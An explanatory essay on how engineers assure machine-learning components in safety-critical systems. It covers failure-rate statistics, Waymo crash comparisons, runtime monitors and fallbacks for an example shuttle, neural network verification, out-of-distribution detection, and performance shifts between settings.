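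Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, the observer should give it roughly a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without one. After a thousand years without a failure, the observer has only even odds on the next thousand, far less confidence than an aviation regulator wants. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as a good process or past products, could close a gap that large.

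Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/p bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. If they did so without a single death, the maker would have shown only that its cars are no worse than the average human driver. To estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent, it would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

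### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Under the 3/p bound, a careful team needs the same 60,000 demands as a careless one. An assessor who wants to give the careful team credit can use Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an earlier belief. The usual method requires a full *prior*, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly provide one for a new detector.

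*Conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others, asks for much less. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that this detector misses no more than 5 pedestrians in a million demands." The method fills in the rest with the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement. It places all of the 80 per cent at exactly 5 in a million, and all of the remaining 20 per cent just above the limit of 5 in 100,000, where a bad detector is hardest to tell from a good one. Write θ for the assessor's confidence, ε for the better rate and L for the limit. After n demands without a miss, the probability that the detector is within its limit is at least

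θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 5 in a million | Clean demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65,000 |
| 80% | 35,000 |
| 90% | 17,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor starts out 50 per cent confident in the detector, the Bayesian test is slightly longer than the 60,000 demands of the simple bound. It is longer because its result is a stronger statement, a probability about this detector rather than a property of the test. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent confident needs no test at all, so the method's reliability depends on how well justified that initial confidence is.

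An assessor could base the opinion on learning-assurance records, but nobody knows how often a well-documented process yields a detector this good. McDermid made the same complaint about software standards. The assessor also mustn't use the same test results both to form the opinion and to update it. The demands still have to be independent and typical of real use, and the detector must not change during the test.

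If the detector misses even once, the final confidence falls to zero. The least favourable belief then places the whole 80 per cent on a detector that never fails, which the miss has ruled out. To get a confidence above zero, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate they find believable.

### Estimating reliability from the operational profile

Xingyu Zhao and co-authors used conservative Bayesian inference on Kalra and Paddock's problem, but without explaining where a developer would get the prior knowledge. Some of them then proposed a source for it, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe. Their method starts from the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. For the shuttle, an invented profile might look like this:

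| Situation | Share of demands | Misses per 100,000 demands | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dusk | 8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Rain at night | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| All demands | 100% | | 3.7 |

The detector is within its limit of 5, though more than half of its misses come from the rarest situation.

Dong and colleagues do the same sum over small regions of possible inputs, which they call cells. They make each cell small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct label, relying on a finding that pictures of different things are always some minimum distance apart. They use collected data to estimate how likely an input in use is to fall in each cell. They then measure *local robustness* by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting how many the network gets wrong. They multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use and add the results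 to estimate the chance that the network will misclassify the next input in use.

They tried this on artificial data in which each input is a point on a square.

| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The two columns should be close, because the method assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile, in which case an ordinary test error estimates the same quantity. The estimate is nearly ten times lower for the sparse data. A likely reason is the empty cells, which contain no collected data and so have no known label. Dong and colleagues label these by a vote of the network's own predictions, so if the network is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the method counts it as right.

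The confidence bound also looks too tight. For the main example they give an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent, but they seem to have used the variance where their formula calls for its square root. Unless they mislabelled the variance, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

Real photographs have too many pixels for anyone to check every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a few features, estimate the profile from those, and test a random selection of cells. The approach is most useful for finding which situations contribute most to the failure rate. The labels need an independent check before the approach can serve as a source of prior confidence.

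### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of measured outcomes for a driverless system comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are derived from its published percentages. The intervals come from the same kind of exact Poisson calculation that Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human rate taken as known.

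| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo calculates the human figures from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the any-injury figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in any-injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

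Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. Counting crashes for the humans but vehicles for Waymo would make the humans look almost twice as safe as they are, because American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo can't adjust for some other differences, such as time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

The company's own staff did this analysis, using crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator. They publish the data and have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked the claim independently, although it also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged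 whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

Teoh and colleagues find that Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. That 81 per cent reduction almost exactly matches Waymo's own figure, but the two analyses use very different human rates. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area there, and they leave out minor Waymo crashes instead of correcting for unreported crashes. They find 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city, while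 Waymo finds 90 per cent fewer. Both analyses indicate that the cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the reduction in any one city depends heavily on how the researchers define the comparison.

A crash rate estimated from a small count can be too high or too low. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but the estimate was based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. In Waymo's larger and more recent data, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

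Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries but not the reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. The study found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than among drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

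None of this applies to Waymo's competitors, which don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the regulator, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that the present data collection system could not keep track of a large expansion. If regulators want to rely on measured outcomes, they need to make companies report miles as well as crashes.

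### What the record says about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only if there are no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. A comparison that ignores fault has to include this crash. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

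Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had one for every 45 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

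At that human rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's cars would need to have been in at most one for the difference to be convincing. If they were twice as safe as human drivers, they would have only about a 20 per cent chance of that result. The record on serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, but nobody has measured one yet.

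### From crash rates to a release decision

Waymo decides whether a new software version is safe enough by assessing it against approval guidelines before release. It does not use the crash comparison to make that decision, but uses the later crash record to check whether the approval process works.

*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) outlines how the parts fit together. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the daily running of the fleet. It sets acceptance criteria for tasks such as avoiding collisions, completing journeys and obeying the rules of the road. Before release, engineers use simulation and road testing to predict how the new version will perform on these criteria. After release, they compare the predictions with events on the road and revise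 both the software and the process. Reviewers separately check whether the criteria support the safety claim and whether the evidence represents the driving the cars will do.

Crash counts that beat the human benchmark show a positive risk balance, but they don't show that the car drives like a competent and careful person. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers. In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo instead compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

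Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's driving software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test the software before anyone gets hurt, but the results depend on the simulator and on how its other road users behave.

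The main strength of this arrangement is that an over-optimistic forecast of injury crashes will show up in the count within months, while one of deaths could go unnoticed for years. Outsiders can also recalculate the crash comparison from Waymo's public files, but they cannot do the same for its release decisions.

### Exposure, updates and new streets

Measuring a system's rate of harm on public roads exposes people to the system before anyone knows the rate. Defenders of measured outcomes can answer that very dangerous systems can be detected early. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 4 injury crashes per million miles. A car five times as dangerous would have about 19, and a company that started with a small fleet and a rule for stopping could withdraw the car long before it reached a million miles. Safety drivers reduce the exposure further.

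Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But this assumes that the cars are already better, which the early miles are supposed to establish. The first miles therefore need another justification, which has to come from the development process, a safety argument and tests away from the public.

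Software updates raise a harder problem because, strictly speaking, each new version has no safety record. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, arguing that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part. Roughly a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions make up much of the total. But a release that was no safer than an average human driver and ran for 5 million miles would add about one serious-injury crash to the existing three, and nobody could identify that release from the pooled record. Waymo has had to recall software for faults discovered in service, so a bad release is a real possibility.

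A developer can rerun old scenarios on the new version to check whether anything has become worse. It can also use conservative Bayesian inference to treat the old version's record as prior evidence, where θ is the developer's confidence that the update did no harm. That confidence is easier to justify for a corrected speed limit on a map than for a retrained network, whose response to every image may have changed.

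The mix of situations changes too. In winter, the campus shuttle might meet 20 per cent of its pedestrians at dusk and 5 per cent in rain at night. The detector's overall miss rate then rises from 3.7 to 7.75 per 100,000 demands, well over the limit, although the detector hasn't changed. An operator who knows the rate in each situation can predict this and take the shuttles off the road after dark.

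Waymo's figures come from five of its major service areas, none of which gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold in places where the company has yet to operate. Reweighting cannot supply a rate for conditions in which the system has never driven. An operator whose shuttles have never driven in snow therefore has no measured rate for snow, however many crash-free miles they have driven in the sun.

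## The case for not relying on the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend making safety depend on parts that engineers understand, and they use a dedicated shuttle track as an example. The hospital could run its shuttles on a fenced track, which would keep pedestrians out of their path in any weather. Nobody would then need to know how often the detector misses people.

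The argument starts from the finding that testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Makers of flight software therefore get most of their confidence from studying the design until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Testing then counts for much more. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n hours without a failure, the odds of another n are even. An assessor who was already 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults can consider another 10n likely.

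That earlier confidence comes from knowing how a component works, and developers don't know this about a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. They welcome careful training and testing, but would rather base a strong safety claim on a *guard*, a simpler component that monitors the network and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

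### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers can often document that a system is safe without proving anything about the network inside it. They also warn that developers who insist on a provably safe network may have to restrict what it can learn, and so lose the benefit of using it.

Winther and Fredriksen use the example of a car, where adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use a neural network because a separate function prevents collisions if they go wrong. Lane keeping and collision avoidance are safety functions, which they would build without machine learning. The car would follow a cable buried in the road and avoid collisions using radar or laser sensors with simple rules.

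A hospital could bury a cable under one campus road, but burying cables under all of a country's roads would be difficult. The simple rules may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only part of that total. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

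Nuclear sites offer more room for this approach, because operators control what goes on there. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three arguments an operator could make. The operator may be able to show that the network's failures do no harm, for example because the network only adjusts settings within a range where every combination is safe. If failures could do harm, the operator can argue that other equipment or people will prevent it. Failing that, the operator can argue that the network is worth its risk because it prevents or reduces larger risks.

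Adelard cautions that if limits on the system make its failures harmless, a random number generator would also be safe within them, so the operator still has to show that the network is better than conventional equipment.

### A proposal, a check and a fallback

When a network's failures could do harm, engineers often add a runtime monitor and a fallback. On the campus shuttle, they might work like this:

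1. The learned detector finds nobody in the camera image, and the driving software proposes to continue at 20 km/h.
2. A laser scanner at knee height measures the distance to the nearest object in the shuttle's path. It doesn't try to recognise the object.
3. A few lines of ordinary code compare this distance with a safe limit.
4. If the object is too close, the code overrides the driving software and applies the brakes.

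The limit comes from the distance the automated shuttle needs to stop, which is vt + v²/(2a) for speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a. At 20 km/h, this gives the 4.2 metres mentioned earlier. The engineers add a margin and set the limit at 5 metres.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the requirement on an emergency braking system, EB, as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of situations known to be safe. Braking from any situation in S must lead only to situations in S. For the shuttle, S could contain every combination of speed and gap in which there is room to stop. While the shuttle brakes, the gap to a stationary object and the distance it still needs to stop shrink by the same amount, so it stops before reaching the object. An engineer can check this proof on one sheet of paper, and the proof doesn't depend on what the network does.

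The proof also depends on assumptions. On wet leaves the brakes might slow the shuttle at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, and it would then need 6.3 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking towards the shuttle also shortens the gap.

Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that engineers have to support when the monitor and fallback are all that keeps people safe. The monitor must act before the system becomes unsafe, the fallback must be able to prevent harm once it takes over, and neither the network nor the monitor may stop the fallback from working. If the network's computer and the brake controller share a fuse, for example, a short circuit in the computer could also disable the brakes. Engineers can support all three claims with established methods, and none of the claims concerns how well the network performs. Winther and Fredriksen would therefore let the network keep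 learning in service, which aircraft and car regulators currently rule out.

The design works only if there is something safe to fall back on. A shuttle can stop, but Adelard points out that for many other tasks the monitor has to hand control to a person, because if a conventional system could take over, people would have used it instead of the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example that needs no person, in which an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, and ordinary navigation and guidance software can detect when it leaves and steer it back.

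### How much testing a monitor saves

On its own, the shuttle's detector may miss at most 5 pedestrians in 100,000 demands, and showing this takes 60,000 demands without a miss. Suppose a monitor fails to stop the shuttle for 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses, and that these failures occur at random. If p is the detector's miss rate, both parts fail on p/100 of demands. That fraction must not exceed 5 in 100,000, so the detector may miss up to 5 people in 1,000. By the 3/p rule, 600 demands without a miss are enough to show this. On a test track with twelve staged demands an hour, the test would take 50 hours instead of 5,000.

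The calculation depends heavily on the words "at random". Steam from the hospital laundry can blur the camera image and scatter the laser beam at the same moment. If 10 per cent of the detector's misses happen in conditions that also defeat the monitor, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest, the requirement becomes

p × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = p × 0.109 ≤ 5/100,000

The detector may now miss only about 4.6 people in 10,000, and the test grows to about 6,500 demands.

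| Share of the detector's misses that also defeat the monitor | Misses allowed | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 1,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 4.6 in 10,000 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 9.9 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| All | 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Buying a better scanner barely helps, because the test would still take 6,000 demands even if the scanner failed only in the shared 10 per cent of cases. The engineers would do better to look for a sensor that steam doesn't affect.

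They also need a way to know that the share is 10 per cent and not 50. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, there is no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. To show directly that the shuttle's monitor lets through no more than 10.9 per cent of the detector's misses, the engineers would need to see it catch about 28 of them in a row. A detector that misses 4.6 people in 10,000 would take about 60,000 demands to produce 28 misses, so the engineers would still have to run the test they had hoped to avoid.

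They could provoke misses faster on the track with fog machines and dark coats. But this would show them the share only for staged misses, and real misses might have other causes. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can establish modest confidence in independence. For a scanner and a camera that work on different physical principles, that might justify the 10 per cent row of the table, but it would not justify the top row.

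### The cost of needless braking

The scanner also raises false alarms. Suppose it takes ten readings a second and one in a million is a false alarm. Each shuttle then brakes hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. The operator's fifty shuttles drive a combined 200,000 hours a year, so they make about 7,200 needless emergency stops. Pedestrians step out in front of them about 200 times that year, and a detector that misses 5 in 1,000 will miss one of those people. If one emergency stop in 7,200 throws a standing patient to the floor and breaks a hip, the monitor causes about one serious injury for each one it prevents.

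The engineers could require three bad readings in a row before the shuttle brakes. This would remove most isolated false alarms, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and 1.1 metres to the stopping distance, which would then exceed the 5-metre limit.

Winther and Fredriksen treat needless interventions as a reliability problem, which engineers can handle with less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, where an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. Rueß and Burton treat wrongful emergency braking as a possible cause of severe harm, and they are surely correct for a vehicle with standing passengers or traffic behind it.

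People who find a guard annoying may also switch it off. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two before switching to a bicycle, then "unknown", then a bicycle again. It never determined where she was going. A guard that checked only for something solid in the way would not have needed to classify her. American accident investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber had also restricted its own software's emergency braking to avoid erratic stops.

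Nuclear plants make unwanted shutdowns rare by adding a limitation system between the control system and the shutdown system. The control system runs the plant, the limitation system makes gentle corrections when conditions drift, and the simple shutdown system acts only if both have failed. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. A car's main network might detect a cardboard box ahead and plan to drive over it, and a simple emergency guard would brake hard at the last moment. A second, more cautious network could change lanes well before that. Developers need to prove little about the second network because the guard still brakes if that network fails.

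However, the second network must perceive the road independently of the main one. Some published designs check the car's planned movements against the main network's list of detected objects. If the main network missed a pedestrian, she isn't on that list, and the check will approve a path that would hit her.

### Proving things about a network

Where no simple guard is enough, engineers can try to prove properties of the network itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak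 or strong turns to the left or right.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when a fast aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at the drone. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, which testing could not do. For another property, they found a counterexample, an input for which the network gave advice that the property ruled out.

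A toy network with one input, x, shows how a verification tool works. Its two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and its output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The tool first calculates that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. The true output is always 1, but this bound is too loose because the tool bounds each neuron separately, and one is low whenever the other is high. The tool therefore splits the range in half. When x is at most 0.5, the first neuron is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1. In the other half, these limits are swapped. The sum is at most 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof.

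The number of cases grows quickly as more inputs are split. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 cases. Doing the same for a tiny colour image with 3,072 inputs would produce more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tools for larger networks therefore split on neurons rather than inputs, and use tighter bounds to reduce the number of splits needed.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the problems on which the leading tools compete each year.

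| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller, for proofs of stability | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of network that teams attempt, but the questions about a large network may be very modest. The competition sets 18 questions about VGGNet16 and allows six hours in total to answer them. For image classifiers, a typical question is whether any small change to the pixels of a single picture could change the classifier's output.

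A proof can also be wrong because of a flaw in the tool that produced it. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a proof may not hold when an output is very close to the limit. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, yet the developer of one entry describes some of its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The tool that came second was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant, and an aviation regulator would presumably want to know who had checked it.

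The main obstacle for the shuttle is specification rather than size. ACAS Xu takes distance as an input, so anyone can write "an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead" as a condition on its inputs. The shuttle's detector takes the brightness values of pixels, and no range of those values corresponds to "there is a pedestrian". Rueß and Burton call such a shortfall in specification a *semantic gap*, which is much the same as Habli's under-specificity.

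Researchers usually prove *robustness* instead. They take a picture that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the network's answer will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A picture of a woman in a rain poncho differs from the original by more than that, so the proof doesn't cover her. Bloomfield and Rushby report that guaranteed robustness had not yet scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and add that people want a detector that is right about what is there, rather than one that is robust.

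One of the competition's problems suggests a way around this. It combines a network trained to generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance with the network that examines the images. The combined network has only five inputs, including the distance, so a condition such as "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" is easy to write. The proof then covers every vehicle the generator can draw, but someone still has to show that real vehicles look like the generated ones.

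### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes extending formal proof to much more capable systems. In this approach, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. For the shuttle, the world model would contain the physics of braking and how pedestrians move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision per hour. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supports related work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

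Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, see this proposal as an exception among AI safety plans, most of which rely on weak methods such as adjusting the model and trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they find that it includes only three of the eight steps they count in engineering a critical system. It leaves out hazard analysis, the check that the safety requirements cover all the hazards, and the overall safety argument, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. They attribute accidents of modern aircraft to faulty requirements and none to faulty verification. On that record, the proposal would strengthen verification, which is already the most reliable step.

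This criticism is a little harsh, because the record comes from conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that verification is one of the steps that machine learning makes difficult, so better verification tools would be welcome. Their point about the world model is harder to answer. If the model contains the mower maker's mistake about how fast children run, a child can get hurt even if the verifier's proof is flawless. Somebody still has to compare the model with the world, using observation and expert judgement as safety engineers always have.

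Today's tools attempt proofs on a much smaller scale. In the 2026 competition, the nearest thing to the full scheme is perhaps a set of twelve networks for control systems. Each comes with a *certificate*, a function meant to show that the controller keeps the system within safe bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, these networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

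Large AI companies had published little work of this kind by mid-2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two concerned "safety by design", a category that includes formal proofs. The companies may have done more without publishing it.

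Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is "safe by design". He means something close to Kletz's idea of leaving the hazard out. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One planned use is to guard other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

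Like the shuttle, this system has a proposal, a check and a fallback, but its monitor is a large learned model. The monitor could judge actions that a laser scanner could not. However, nobody could verify it with a sheet of paper, and Bloomfield and Rushby would class the whole system as lacking an assured guard. The system's safety would depend on whether the probabilities were accurate, including for actions unlike any in the training data.

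### Recognising the unfamiliar

Designers would like a network, or a separate monitor, to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data so that the system can switch to the fallback. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. One attempt, the safety cage in the SMIRK braking system, rejected many pictures of a construction worker.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study learners that see only familiar examples during training and must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. They prove that in several settings no method can guarantee, for every kind of unfamiliar input, that its error will approach the lowest possible as it gets more training examples.

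One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar things can look alike. A grey shape at dusk may be a pedestrian, which the network was trained to recognize, or a goat, which it wasn't. If the two produce the same picture, no rule can get both right. Another is that any finite set of training examples has gaps, and an input that falls into one may be a familiar kind of thing that happened not to turn up in training, or something new. Fang and colleagues also find that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, which leaves room for methods that work on particular kinds of data.

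*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reports that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. But several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, in which, roughly, the number of training examples needed may depend on the inputs the detector faces. This is more encouraging for researchers than for an inspector, who has to decide before the shuttle enters service whether a million pictures are enough.

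For now, Adelard advises nuclear operators not to rely heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. These monitors learn what is familiar from the training data, so they inherit any gaps in that data. The network's own confidence score doesn't solve the problem either, because it is at best an approximation. Adelard says nobody should read it as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

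Adelard suggests controlling the surroundings where possible. The hospital can put lamps along the campus road and a light meter on each shuttle, and stop the shuttle when the reading falls too low, instead of using a network to detect when a picture is too dark. An engineer can test a light meter in an afternoon. No such meter exists for a visitor in a carnival costume, so the shuttle would have to rely on the laser scanner to stop for him.

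## Whether evidence carries over to unseen situations

For conditions that no light meter can detect, the campus shuttle's operator has to assume the detector will do about as well in service as it did in tests. Defenders of lifecycle evidence think developers can justify this assumption by stating the operational design domain precisely, keeping the system inside it and collecting data that represent it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same premise behind safety cases in general, which work when a system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

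Sceptics ask what "similar" means for a trained network. An engineer who has tested a bridge with 40 tonnes knows it will hold 39 because she understands how steel carries a load. Nobody has a comparable theory for a detector, which can give different answers for two pictures that look alike to a person, and nobody can list beforehand which differences will change the answer.

If no kind of situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, and the system fails at the same rate in any given kind of situation in both settings, then its overall failure rate in use is at most k times its rate in the test. Anyone who relies on the test to argue that risk is acceptable therefore needs to show that k is small. If a situation occurs in use but never appeared in the test, no such k exists, and the test results put no limit on how often the system will fail there. The National Academies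 report treats as an open question whether engineers can analyse a task well enough to bound how far conditions will shift.

### The same network at another hospital

Developers of medical imaging systems often train on data from a university hospital and then install the system somewhere with different patients, such as military veterans. In an invented example, a network that detects fractures in X-rays misses 5 per cent of fractures in patients with metal implants, which can hide part of the bone, and 0.1 per cent in other patients. Patients with implants make up 1 per cent of the test cases at the university hospital and 10 per cent of the cases at a veterans' hospital.

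Test: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

Use: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The network misses about four times as many fractures as the test suggested, although nobody has changed it.

A bigger test at the university hospital would estimate the miss rate there more precisely, but the estimate would still be wrong for the veterans. With 10,000 fractures, the developers would see about 15 misses and calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.25 per cent. With a million fractures, the interval would narrow to between 0.14 and 0.16 per cent.

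If the developers had counted implant patients separately, they could have reweighted the results, as the shuttle's operator can for winter. But 10,000 test cases would include only about 100 patients with implants and 5 misses among them. The miss rate for these patients could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11 per cent, which puts the overall miss rate at the veterans' hospital between 0.25 and 1.2 per cent.

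Ordinary training encourages this weakness because it minimises an average. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the miss rate for most patients from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent and raise it for implant patients from 5 to 5.5 per cent. The overall miss rate at the university hospital would fall from 0.149 to 0.144 per cent, so training would tend to make the change, even though the rate at the veterans' hospital would rise from 0.59 to 0.63 per cent.

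### Data in place of a specification

A programmer could write a separate rule for patients with implants. According to the National Academies report, a learned component's specification is its training examples, and it is always incomplete. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 forms, and developers might collect a million, so they have to assume that the network will give sensible answers for inputs that fall between those examples.

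In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin showed how training examples can teach a classifier the wrong thing. They trained one to tell wolves from huskies using 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to look for snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had produced the answer.

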